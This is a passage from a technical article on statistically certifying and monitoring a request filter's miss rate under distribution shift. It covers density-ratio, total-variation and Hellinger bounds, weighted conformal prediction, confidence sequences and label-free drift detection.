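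After the policy narrows, the operator can remove the newly permitted cases from the old test sample and recompute the bound. If 180 of 300 clean positives remain, the bound is 1.65%. A wider policy is harder to handle because the old sample of positives contains none of the newly prohibited requests, so reviewers have to find examples of them.

### How far a certified 1% can rise

Let P be the distribution of positives during the test and Q their distribution in use. The filter is fixed, so the set M of requests it would miss is also fixed. Its miss rate is R = P(M) in the test and R* = Q(M) in use. If Q can be anything, R* can reach 100%, because every new positive could fall in M. Any useful bound on R* therefore needs a limit on how far Q is from P, and there are several ways to state one.

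The simplest is a limit on the *density ratio*. If no kind of positive becomes more than c times as common, the probability of any set of positives grows by at most a factor of c, so

R* ≤ cR

With c = 3, a certified 1% becomes 3%.

The *total-variation distance* d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of cases. M is one such set, so

R* ≤ R + d

A distance of 0.05 turns 1% into 6%.

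The *chi-square divergence* D also uses the density ratio. Write w(x) for the number of times more common request x is under Q than under P. D is the average of (w−1)² over the old positives, which makes it the variance of w. The increase R* − R equals the covariance, under P, between w and a variable that is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

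R* ≤ R + √(D R(1−R))

With D = 0.1, the second term is 3.1 percentage points, and the bound is about 4.1%.

Finally, suppose a new kind of request makes up a share s of positives, the filter misses a share m of that kind, and the other positives keep their old mix. Then

R* = (1−s)R + sm

If the new kind makes up 5% of positives and the filter misses half of it, the miss rate is 0.95% + 2.5%, or about 3.5%.

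The table applies each formula to the filter, and to a filter ten times as good.

| Limit on the change among positives | New bound if the old one was 1% | New bound if the old one was 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No kind more than 3 times as common | 3% | 0.3% |
| Total-variation distance at most 0.05 | 6% | 5.1% |
| Chi-square divergence at most 0.1 | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| New kind makes up 5%, half of it missed | 3.5% | 2.6% |

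Only the density-ratio limit preserves the whole advantage of the better filter. The total-variation limit adds five percentage points to any miss rate, however small. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note the same weakness in their own additive bound, which can allow a substantial increase in error when the target error rate is extremely low.

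An operator who expects a shift can certify the filter to a lower miss rate beforehand. To stay within 1% after a threefold change, the filter needs a certified miss rate of 0.33%, which takes about 900 clean positives instead of 299. Under the chi-square limit, it needs a certified miss rate of 0.084%, which takes about 3,600. Under the total-variation limit, no test is large enough, because a filter that missed nothing in the old population could still miss 5% in the new one.

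All four formulas increase with R at such low rates, so the operator can substitute the Clopper–Pearson bound for R and keep the 95% confidence. If the operator estimates the limit on the shift from data, the probability that the estimate is wrong adds to δ.

### Which of these limits data can check

The first three bounds are as tight as their assumptions allow. The threefold bound, for example, is reached if exactly the requests that the filter misses become three times as common. The operator can therefore rely on a bound only if it can justify the limit that the bound assumes.

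The density-ratio limit does not hold if a new kind of positive appears, because the ratio is infinite for any kind that was absent from P. For known categories, the operator can compare frequencies in old and new labelled samples, but this check can miss changes within a category. For example, the share of requests in one language may be stable while a particular trick in that language becomes ten times as common.

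The total-variation limit does allow new kinds, up to 5% of positives in the example. Data can show that the distance is large. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell new positives from old ones, and on fresh cases it labels 60% of the new ones and 40% of the old ones as new. Apart from sampling error, the distance is then at least 0.2. But a classifier that fails to separate them does not show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

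The chi-square limit allows large changes in rare kinds. With D = 0.1, a kind that made up 0.1% of positives can become eleven times as common without breaking the limit. An entirely new kind breaks this limit too. D is also as hard to bound from samples as the total-variation distance.

The new-kind formula needs only two numbers, s and m, but estimating them requires labelled examples that reviewers found without relying on the filter. The formula also assumes that the rest of the mix has stayed the same, which someone has to check separately.

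Comparing only the outcomes, catch or miss, instead of whole requests would be enough. The total-variation distance between the old and new outcomes is the difference between R* and R, and measuring it requires testing the filter again on new positives.

### Certificates that cover a set of distributions

A *distributionally robust certificate* bounds the miss rate for every distribution within a stated distance of the tested one. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive such a bound from the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Its square is half the integral of (√p − √q)², where p and q are the two densities. If the distance between the old and new positives is at most ρ, their result for yes-or-no errors gives

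R* ≤ R + 2(1−ρ²)√(h R(1−R)) + h(1−2R), where h = ρ²(2−ρ²)

This holds if ρ² is at most 1−√R. For a certified miss rate of 1%, the bound rises to 2.9% at a distance of 0.05, 5.7% at 0.1, and 14% at 0.2.

The method needs only the model's losses on the test data. Earlier certificates mostly used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, and they required smooth models. In a small synthetic comparison, Weber and colleagues found that two such certificates became loose as the network grew, while theirs barely changed. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) still uses the Wasserstein distance. It assumes covariate shift and a loss that changes gradually with the model's prediction. A loss that counts misses doesn't meet the second condition, because a tiny change in score at the threshold turns a catch into a miss.

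The Hellinger bound is tighter for some shifts than for others. Weber and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which the digits 0–4 were green and 5–9 were red, then mixed in images with the colours swapped. The classifier had learned to rely on colour, and the bound stayed close to its measured error. This is because the formula gives the exact error when a classifier is perfect on the original images and always wrong on the swapped ones. If 10% of the images in the mixture are swapped, for example, the error and the bound are both exactly 10%.

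The certificate is loose for less hostile shifts. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for an image dataset and a dataset of reviews. The certificates were valid, but there was a clear gap between them and the measured errors, partly because random changes rarely come near the worst case and partly because the certificate also covers every other type of shift at the same distance.

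Knowing specifically how the cases have shifted can give a much tighter bound. If the filter misses every case of a new kind that makes up 5% of positives, the new-kind formula gives a bound of 6%. The general formula gives 10.2% for the same change, which has a Hellinger distance of 0.16.

The finite-sample version uses Hoeffding's inequality, so it is even looser at low miss rates. An operator who counts misses can instead put the exact binomial bound into the formula above.

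The harder problem is obtaining the distance ρ. Weber and colleagues write that estimating the Hellinger distance from data remains largely an open problem for realistic cases, so someone has to supply a value. Later certificates also need this value. *C-RAG* (2024) uses the same bound for language models that look up documents before answering, and *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) builds fairness certificates on the Hellinger distance. The fairness paper also gives inequalities for converting between distances, but converting can make the bound much looser. If the total-variation distance is 0.05, the Hellinger distance can be as high as 0.22, and the Hellinger formula then gives an upper bound of 16% on the miss rate, compared with 6% from the total-variation formula directly.

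### Reweighting the calibration sample

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, it can give more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) applies this weighting to *conformal prediction*, the method that conformal risk control generalises. Conformal prediction produces a range or set of answers for each case, and its *coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true answer. A filter misses a positive case when the set for that case leaves out the true answer.

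The weight of a case is w(x), the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. For a new request x, the operator picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(w(x) + total weight of missed calibration positives) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration positives) ≤ α

With equal weights, this is the ordinary average guarantee, k/(n+1) ≤ α. Otherwise, the threshold depends on the request's weight. For example, if 1,000 calibration positives have a total weight of 1,000 and α = 1%, the filter has to flag every request with a weight above about ten, whatever its score.

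The method assumes that each input keeps its label. The operator can then estimate the weights from unlabelled traffic, because the ratio for positives is the ratio for all traffic multiplied by a constant, and the constant cancels. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, they set the weight to p/(1−p).

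"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" reports a test of weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target of 90% coverage. Each of 5,000 trials used a quarter of the data to fit a model and another quarter to calibrate it, then resampled the rest to create a known shift. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it, so its error rate rose from 9.8% to 17.8%. Weighting the calibration data to account for the shift raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

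Although these data have only five input variables, one of the two estimation methods, a random forest, sometimes assigned a probability of exactly 1. This makes the weight infinite, so the researchers had to cap the forest's probabilities. Text has far more dimensions. Also, 199 of every 200 requests to the filter are permitted, so a classifier trained on all traffic would mostly learn how the permitted requests had changed.

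Reweighting also costs data. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which is roughly n/(1+D), where D is the chi-square divergence. Suppose one kind of request rises from 10% to 50% of positives. Its weight is 5 and that of the others is 0.56, so 300 calibration positives are worth only about 108. In the aerofoil experiment, this loss fully explained why coverage varied more between trials with weights than without them.

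The effective sample size indicates variability but does not give a valid bound on its own. The binomial formula gives 2.7% for 108 clean positives. But if all the filter's misses are of the kind that grew fivefold, 300 clean positives are compatible with a new miss rate of 5%.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the weighted guarantee from coverage to other losses, including the miss rate. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the extended guarantee still holds only on average. The guarantee also requires the true weights, and whether it holds with estimated weights is an open question.

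*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides a high-probability guarantee under shift when the weights are known, with a margin that depends on the sum of their squares. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) requires a maximum weight. Cutting off larger weights makes the estimate more stable but generally biases it. The bias is dangerous if the largest weights belong to kinds of requests that a filter often misses.

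### Gradual drift and the coverage gap

Barber and colleagues take a different approach, which doesn't require the operator to know the shift. The operator fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, usually a higher one for recent cases. Write Z for the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ for the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The probability of an error is then at most

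α + Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the distributions of Z and Zⁱ. The second term is the limit on the *coverage gap*. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing, every dᵢ is zero, and the weights cost no coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook treatment, therefore recommends them as protection against possible drift. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on the same theorem for losses other than coverage.

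Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper version, which compares the model's errors, rather than the complete data, before and after the swap. A change in a feature that doesn't affect the errors then adds nothing to the gap.

The theorem's generality can make its bound looser. For independent cases, dᵢ can be almost twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. If all the calibration positives come from one distribution and the new ones from another at a distance of 0.05, the theorem bounds the miss rate at nearly 11%, while the simple total-variation formula gives 6%.

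The theorem is more useful for gradual drift. Suppose the distribution moves by at most ε with each positive, and the operator multiplies a case's weight by a decay factor ρ each time a newer positive arrives. Barber and colleagues show that the coverage gap is then at most 2ε/(1−ρ). A smaller ρ lowers this limit by reducing the weight of old cases faster, but it leaves less data. Even with a very long history, a target miss rate below 1−ρ would force the filter to flag everything.

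For the request filter, a drift of 0.05 a month means an ε of 0.00001 per prohibited request. With the best trade-off, a ρ of about 0.9955, the lowest miss rate the theorem can guarantee is 0.9%. This barely meets the 1% limit, and the guarantee holds only on average and only if reviewers find and label every prohibited request. If they find a random tenth, the distribution moves ten times as far between labelled prohibited requests, and the lowest miss rate the theorem can guarantee rises to 2.8%.

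After a sudden change, the gap is at most ρᵏ, where k is the number of positives since the change. With the same ρ, this limit falls to 0.1 percentage points after about 1,500 positives, or nine days of complete labelling.

Barber and colleagues tried the method on Australian electricity data, predicting transfers between two states at 3,444 points over two and a half years. With a target of 90%, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of outcomes and the weighted method covered 89.0%, with prediction intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, the ordinary method covered 89.9%. With the data in the original order, coverage was below average for a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the outcomes were noisier.

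Differences between places can reduce coverage more. In a second experiment, Barber and colleagues predicted changes in the Democratic vote in the 2020 United States presidential election. They calibrated on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and tested on 1,957 counties elsewhere. The ordinary method with a linear model covered only 74.3% of the test counties.

### Why unlabelled traffic is not enough

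Every method that relies on unlabelled data must assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Suppose 200 requests a month mention a certain plant, the filter passes them all, and they are all harmless. The next month's requests are identical word for word, but the plant's name has become slang for a banned drug, and all 200 senders are asking where to buy it. The filter still passes them, so its miss rate rises from 1% to 4.8%.

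Unlabelled traffic is identical in the two months, so any calculation based on it gives the same bound for both. To be valid in the second month, that bound must be at least 4.8%. If the phrase appeared in 20,000 requests instead of 200, the miss rate would be 80%. Unlabelled data can't rule out that rate, even with more data or a better model.

The same argument applies to detection, since an alarm that monitors only inputs cannot detect a change that doesn't affect them. It can still detect changes in the inputs.

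Barber and colleagues similarly acknowledge that if new cases bear no resemblance to the calibration data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. They leave open whether a procedure could determine from the data when its own guarantee is likely to hold. For the filter, the solution is to label a random sample of new traffic, including requests that the filter passed.

### Miss rates measured on unfamiliar cases

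Many evaluations of calibrated systems split one pool of data at random, which makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues pooled images of gut polyps from five public collections and split them at random 1,000 times, each time calibrating on 1,000 images and testing on the other 781. With a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed, the average share missed was 9.87%. This confirms the theory for new images from the same pool but does not show what share the system would miss at a hospital that contributed no images to the pool.

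*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) includes results on shifted data from ImageNet-V2, a separate image test set, but presents them only as a stress test and claims no robustness to shift.

In *CRC-Screen*, Hasan (2026) measured misses on kinds of positives absent from calibration. The system screens orders for synthetic DNA, where a miss could lead a company to manufacture a dangerous protein. Hasan sampled 200 known toxins and 400 other proteins from a public database. In each of ten rounds, he held out all the toxins from one biological family, such as a group of vipers or spiders, and trained and calibrated the screener on the rest, with α = 5%.

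The standard approach, which looks for similarity to known toxin sequences, could not separate the held-out toxins from harmless proteins, so its calibrated threshold had to flag everything in all ten rounds to meet the limit on misses. The full system also used ratings from five language models and a comparison of text descriptions. It missed no held-out toxins in any family and flagged a harmless protein in only one round.

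Hasan's theoretical ceilings on the average miss rate ran from 24.3% to 49.4%, much higher than the observed rate of zero. He calculated them by adding the estimated total-variation distance between calibration and test scores, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, to the 5% target. Hasan calls these ceilings certified, but a certificate would need a valid upper bound on the distance. He estimated the distances from histograms of a small number of scores and describes the method as a coarse proxy.

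The observed miss rates of zero are also weaker evidence than they look, because the held-out families contained only five to 29 toxins each. If the system misses none of five toxins, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The system also reads descriptions written by curators who already knew that the protein was a toxin, and a customer trying to evade screening would not supply such a description.

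For the largest family, the 29 held-out toxins give an exact binomial bound of 9.8% on the miss rate, if they are a random sample of that family. Hasan calculated a bound of 24.3% for the same family from the other families' toxins and the estimated shift. The 29 labelled toxins from the new population therefore gave a tighter bound than the shift calculation, without any assumption about how far the population had moved.

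## Monitoring a certified system after deployment

Labelled examples of new traffic are the only way to find out whether a certified filter still meets its limit. They usually arrive in small batches, and the operator will want to recompute the bound after each batch. The Clopper–Pearson bound is not valid when recomputed this way, because its 5% error probability covers a single calculation on a sample whose size the tester fixed beforehand.

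### Why repeated checks break an ordinary bound

A filter whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing any one check. If the operator checks after every batch and stops at the first pass, the filter's overall chance of passing can exceed 5%. Statisticians call this problem *optional stopping*. Even with only two checks, the two-stage plan described earlier, which allowed a second chance after one miss in 299 requests, raised the probability of a wrong certificate from 5% to 7.6%.

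With thousands of checks, the error is much larger. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated a monitor with a tolerance of 2% and a nominal error probability of 5%. They counted decisions that changed after a model update rather than misses, but the statistics are the same. They set the true rate at exactly 2%, recomputed the Clopper–Pearson bound every five samples up to 20,000, and stopped as soon as the bound fell to 2%. This procedure wrongly certified the system in 33% of 2,000 repetitions, and half of those certificates came within the first 1,275 samples. Computing the bound only once, at 20,000 samples, wrongly certified the system in 4.4% of repetitions.

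More checks would make the error even larger. The observed rate keeps fluctuating around the true rate, and the fluctuations shrink slightly more slowly than the margin of the ordinary bound. With no limit on the number of checks, a borderline filter is certain to pass eventually. False alarms also become more likely if the operator keeps recomputing a lower bound and reacts the first time it exceeds 1%.

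### Building a confidence sequence from bets

A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds that hold at all times together, so the operator can check them as often as it likes. One way to build it starts with an imaginary bettor who doubts that the miss rate is some value r. The bettor has a capital of 1 and a rival guess q. After each labelled positive, the capital is multiplied by

q/r for a miss, or (1−q)/(1−r) for a catch

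If the miss rate is r, the average multiplier is r × q/r + (1−r) × (1−q)/(1−r), which equals 1. The game is therefore fair, and the capital is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

*Ville's inequality* states that such a capital, if it starts at 1 and never becomes negative, has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. To see why, suppose δ is 0.05 and the bettor stops at 20. Because the game is fair, the expected capital stays at 1 however long the game lasts. If the bettor had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, those cases alone would push the expected capital above 1. A capital of 20 is therefore strong evidence against r, no matter when it occurs.

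The bettor doesn't know which q to choose and can spread the initial capital evenly over all values between 0 and 1. After n positives with k misses, the total capital is

M(r) = 1 / [(n+1) C(n, k) rᵏ (1−r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

The confidence sequence keeps every r for which M(r) is below 1/δ, or equivalently

C(n, k) rᵏ (1−r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > δ/(n+1)

The largest of these values is the upper limit and the smallest is the lower limit. They exclude the true miss rate R only if the bet against R reaches 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ over the entire monitoring period.

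The table is for a filter that misses two of every 500 labelled positives, with δ = 5%. The last column gives the ordinary bound, which is valid only if the operator planned a single calculation at that sample size.

| Labelled positives | Misses | Capital of the bet against 1% | Upper limit of the confidence sequence | Ordinary upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 2 | 0.02 | 2.72% | 1.25% |
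| 1,000 | 4 | 0.05 | 1.82% | 0.91% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 0.40 | 1.30% | 0.72% |
| 3,000 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.09% | 0.65% |
| 4,000 | 16 | 31 | 0.98% | 0.61% |

The ordinary bound is below 1% after 1,000 positives, but the confidence sequence takes almost 4,000 to reach that level. With no misses, the confidence sequence takes 984 positives, compared with 299 for a single test.

Much of this extra data is needed because the method bets on every possible q. An operator who only wants to show that the rate is below a fixed α can restrict the bets to values of q below α. Usama and Qadir put half of the capital on q = 0 and divide the rest equally among nine values from 0.1α to 0.9α. If the true rate is α or more, the bettor can't expect to gain, so Ville's inequality still applies. With these weights, a filter with no misses needs 345 positives, and the filter in the table needs about 2,000. But the test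 can certify only the α declared in advance, whereas the confidence sequence gives limits for every tolerance at once.

In their simulation at a true rate of 2%, the confidence sequence wrongly certified 0.05% of systems and the restricted bets 3.3%, both below the permitted 5%. For systems with a true rate of 1%, half the tolerance, the median sample size at certification was 2,340 with the confidence sequence and 1,070 with the restricted bets. When the ordinary bound was rechecked repeatedly, the median was 390, but the error probability was no longer 5%.

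### An alarm and a continuing demonstration

The operator can raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds α, which shows that the filter violates its tolerance, or require the upper limit to be at most α, which shows that the filter complies. Often neither condition holds.

Suppose reviewers have labelled 300 positives since deployment and found six misses. The observed miss rate is 2%, twice the tolerance, but the confidence sequence runs from 0.27% to 6.6%. Because that range includes the 1% tolerance, the monitor raises no alarm, but the result does not show compliance either. The monitor's guarantee only limits false alarms, so a monitor that receives no labelled positives also meets it, because it never raises an alarm. An operator who reports that "monitoring has found no violation" should therefore also report the upper confidence limit.

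Drift makes the difference larger. The formulas above assume a constant miss rate. If the rate varies, a successful bet against the claim that it never exceeds 1% still shows that it exceeded 1% at some point, which is a good reason for an alarm. But a successful bet against the claim that it never falls below 1% shows only that the filter complied at some point, perhaps many months ago. Showing that the filter still complies requires recent labels or bounds designed for a changing rate.

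### How long detection takes

For an alarm, the bettor bets against the claim that the miss rate is at most 1%. Suppose the bettor's guess is q = 2%. Each miss then doubles the capital, and each catch multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the miss rate really rises to 2%, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.02 ln 2 + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.0039

per labelled positive. The alarm sounds at a capital of 20, whose logarithm is about 3.00. Dividing 3.00 by 0.0039, without rounding, gives about 765 labelled positives. At a prevalence of 0.5%, reviewers have to label some 153,000 randomly sampled requests to find that many, which takes about 1,275 hours at 30 seconds each.

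A cleverer test could not do much better. In general, if the miss rate is R, the average number of labelled positives needed is about

ln(1/δ) / [R ln(R/α) + (1−R) ln((1−R)/(1−α))]

Usama and Qadir prove a lower bound of this form for tests that certify a low rate and almost always succeed, and the same argument applies to alarms. A real alarm takes a little longer because the last miss usually raises the capital above 20 rather than exactly to 20. It takes longer still if the bettor has to split the capital among several guesses.

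The next table applies the formula to an operator who labels 10,000 random requests a month, which takes about 83 hours and yields about 50 positives.

| New miss rate | Labelled positives needed | Random requests to label | Months at 10,000 labels a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 2,737 | 547,000 | 55 |
| 2% | 765 | 153,000 | 15 |
| 3% | 228 | 45,500 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 73 | 14,500 | 1.5 |
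| 10% | 21 | 4,100 | 0.4 |

Such a monitor detects a collapse within weeks but takes 15 months to detect a doubling of the miss rate. In that time, the filter passes about 1,530 prohibited requests instead of the permitted 765. Demonstrating compliance takes even longer. For a filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, the formula gives about 1,940 labelled positives, or more than three years of labelling at this pace.

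These delays also assume that the bettor's capital is 1 when the miss rate rises, but a period with few misses reduces it. After 1,000 labelled positives at a miss rate of 0.5%, the capital in the alarm bet is typically about 0.001. Once the miss rate rises to 2%, the capital takes about 1,700 more labelled positives to return to 1.

The operator can avoid this by starting a new bet every month while the old ones continue. To keep the probability of any false alarm over a year at 5%, the operator gives each of the 12 bets an error probability of 5%/12, so a bet must multiply its capital by 240 instead of 20 to raise an alarm. Detecting a rise in the miss rate to 2% then takes about 1,400 positives, counted from the start of a fresh bet.

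Over an indefinite period, it makes more sense to set the average time between false alarms than the probability of ever having one. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a scheme that starts a new test at every labelled case and sounds the alarm when any of them rejects. If each test has error probability δ, a result by Gary Lorden implies that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. At δ = 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 labelled positives. An average of at least five years at 50 positives a month requires δ = 1/3,000, and at that setting it takes about 2,050 positives to detect a rise in the miss rate to 2%.

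### Late labels and selected labels

A delay in labeling delays the alarm by at least as long. If reviewers take six weeks to label a request, the filter receives about 6,900 more prohibited requests in that time and, at a 2% miss rate, passes about 140 of them. Waiting for labels doesn't in itself raise the false-alarm rate, and Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the monitor to process labels in batches.

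Delays in labelling bias the monitor if they depend on the outcome. For example, reviewers may confirm catches within a day but learn of misses only when someone complains a month later. The labels available at any moment then include too few recent misses. The operator can correct this by grouping requests by arrival day and adding a day's sample to the monitor only when reviewers have labelled all of it.

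Biased selection of requests for labeling can do more damage than delay. Suppose the filter misses half of all prohibited requests and reviewers label only the requests it flags. The filter still flags 2,500 prohibited requests a month, and reviewers never see the ones it misses. Within 12 days, the confidence sequence includes 984 prohibited requests and no misses, so its upper bound on the miss rate falls below 1%. Checking more often doesn't help, because all the labels share the same bias.

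Milder selection can prevent an alarm. If misses are half as likely as catches to receive a label, a true miss rate of 2% appears to be 1.01%. At that rate, the capital in the bet with q = 2% tends to shrink as labels accumulate, so the alarm will probably never sound. The monitor therefore needs the same random or weighted sampling of all requests as the original test.

Labels from the same user can instead cause false alarms. The false-alarm guarantee requires that, given everything the monitor has seen so far, the next labelled positive has at most a 1% chance of being a miss. This condition fails if one person repeatedly sends the same successful trick and reviewers label each copy. Five misses in a row multiply the capital by 32, so a single persistent user could trigger an alarm for a filter that meets its limit. As before, sampling one request per user avoids this.

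### Harmful and benign shifts

Most changes in traffic do not raise the miss rate, so a monitor that reacts to all of them will give many needless warnings. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should warn only when a chosen measure of loss has risen by more than a stated tolerance. They give an example of a benign shift in which the larger of two well-separated groups of points shrinks from 70% of cases to 30%. A classifier that could tell the groups apart before the change still can afterwards.

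Their procedure computes an upper bound on the original loss from a labelled sample, and then a lower confidence sequence on the loss in use. It sounds an alarm when

lower limit in use > upper bound on the original loss + permitted increase

The two bounds split the error probability, for example 2.5% each. With that split, if the loss stays within the permitted increase, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. The method works for any loss with a known maximum and does not assume a particular kind of shift.

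The guarantee holds even if the distribution keeps drifting and the expected loss on new cases changes. The monitor then tracks the average loss since it started. This needs a different confidence sequence, because the usual betting bounds require all cases to have the same expected loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas use one that adapts to the observed variance and allows the expected loss to change. The drawback is that after a long good record, the average rises slowly when performance gets worse. After 10,000 labelled positives at a miss rate of 0.5%, it takes another 5,000 at 2% for the overall average to reach 1%.

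Measuring the increase from the original loss suits a developer deciding when to retrain, but it is less suitable for a certificate. Suppose the filter missed one of 500 positives before deployment, which gives an upper bound of 1.11% using half of the error probability. If the operator permits an increase of half a percentage point, the alarm does not sound until the lower limit exceeds 1.61%, although the certificate's tolerance is 1%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also offer a version with a fixed threshold, which should be α for a certificate.

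*Conformal test martingales* apply the betting idea to a broader claim, that the cases are still exchangeable. The monitor ranks each new case's score among all earlier scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a bettor who backs unusual ranks cannot expect to profit. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a monitor reacts to any departure from the original distribution and depends heavily on the choice of score. It could raise an alarm on the filter, for example, because prohibited requests had become easier to catch.

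*Weighted conformal martingales* reduce this problem by reweighting earlier cases to match an expected shift, using the density ratios from the previous section. The capital then tends to grow only if the cases change in a way the weights do not account for. For example, the monitor can avoid raising an alarm over a known rise in requests from one country but still detect a new kind of request. However, a change that the weights do not cover may still be harmless, and badly estimated weights can cause false alarms. Monitoring the miss rate directly gives a clearer answer if the operator has enough labelled positives to do so.

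### Monitoring inputs without labels

Labels are expensive, so monitors that work without them are appealing. The simplest compare new inputs with old ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of a single feature. To monitor many features, the tester repeats the test for each one and divides the allowed probability of a false alarm among the tests. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares all the features together. It places the inputs in a space defined by a similarity measure and finds the distance between the average positions of the old and new inputs.

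*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) proposes a test that needs less computation. It uses a classifier that gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The share of inputs the classifier answers is called *coverage*. This differs from coverage in conformal prediction, which depends on whether the answers are correct. The method uses the original data to compute bounds on coverage at several thresholds, then raises an alarm if coverage in a window of recent inputs violates these bounds.

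Once the bounds are set, the method no longer needs the original data, whereas the older tests compare every window with the full original sample. In experiments on the ImageNet image collection with three neural networks and changes ranging from simple noise to adversarial images, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that the method performed at least as well as the best existing tests and ran five orders of magnitude faster. However, it detects changes in the inputs and doesn't measure how many more errors the classifier makes.

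Prohibited requests are so rare that a harmful change can easily go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. The filter flags about 24,850 requests a month, and a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2% would lower that number by only 50. The number already varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 156. A wave of homework questions at the start of a school term would change the inputs far more, without making the filter any worse. A test restricted to prohibited requests would avoid this problem, but identifying those requests requires labels.

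### Estimating errors without labels

A monitor can also try to predict the errors themselves. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the size of the first model's error from the input alone. The estimates can be inaccurate as long as they rank most high-error cases above low-error ones. The method uses labelled data from before deployment to choose a cut-off that few low-error cases exceed. After deployment, a confidence sequence tracks the share of cases above the cut-off, and the monitor sounds an alarm if that share clearly exceeds the original share of high-error cases.

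Amoukou and colleagues tested the cut-off on four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. They removed most of the training cases on one side of a feature's median, or a whole category, so that the first model would do badly there. Then they gradually returned the missing cases to the incoming data. The error estimates explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors, but the cut-off still picked out between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Usually less than a quarter of the cases it selected in use had low errors, although this share reached 40% in some settings.

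The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of cases with low true error but high estimated error does not rise above its original level after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this always holds exactly, and they report only small violations in realistic settings. A harmless new topic that resembles the filter's earlier misses would violate the assumption and could cause a false alarm.

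A missed alarm is the greater danger for a certificate, and the assumption doesn't protect against one. The second model learns from the filter's past errors, so if attackers adopt a code word that neither model has seen, the filter passes the requests and the second model may well estimate a low error for them. In the experiments, the researchers deliberately removed certain kinds of cases and later put them back, so they knew in advance where the first model would be weak, whereas attackers look for weaknesses that the developer doesn't know about.

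### The competence-envelope study

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) followed a label-free signal over several months of real data. They define a *competence envelope* as the set of operating conditions in which a model's predictions and its explanations both remain reliable. One of their tests used messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. A classifier trained on 4,000 messages from January 2026 predicted from a message's text whether it would be among the most or least forwarded.

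The published signal is the average of one minus the classifier's confidence in its preferred answer. For a well-calibrated classifier, this average equals the error rate. The true error in the table is the share of all predictions that are wrong, not a miss rate.

| Month of 2026 | Label-free signal | True error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 0.212 | 13.4% |
| February | 0.232 | 24.0% |
| March | 0.247 | 27.5% |
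| April | 0.242 | 30.9% |
| May | 0.242 | 34.6% |

From January to May, the true error rose by 21 percentage points, while the signal rose by only three. After March, the signal fell slightly while the error kept rising. The classifier was underconfident in January and heavily overconfident by May.

Shakhovska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their monitor anticipates failure. They report a rank correlation between signal and error of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for a similar test on Reddit posts about climate, where the true error rose from 15.3% in 2019 to 34.5% in 2023. But each correlation uses only five periods, and five unrelated pairs of numbers would have a rank correlation of at least 0.60 about one time in six. A rank correlation also ignores the size of a change, which is what a certificate has to limit. And each value of the signal describes the same period as the error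 beside it, so the signal can at best reveal an error after it occurs but before the labels arrive.

The signals were more useful for deciding which cases to refer. The classifier's error fell from 29% to 23% when it classified only the 70% of Telegram messages with the lowest estimated risk, and to 19% when it classified only the lowest-risk 50%. A filter operator could send uncertain requests to reviewers in the same way, but this would not remove the errors the classifier makes with high confidence. In a version of the Telegram test with 2,400 training messages, the share of confident errors rose from 2% in January to 9% in May.

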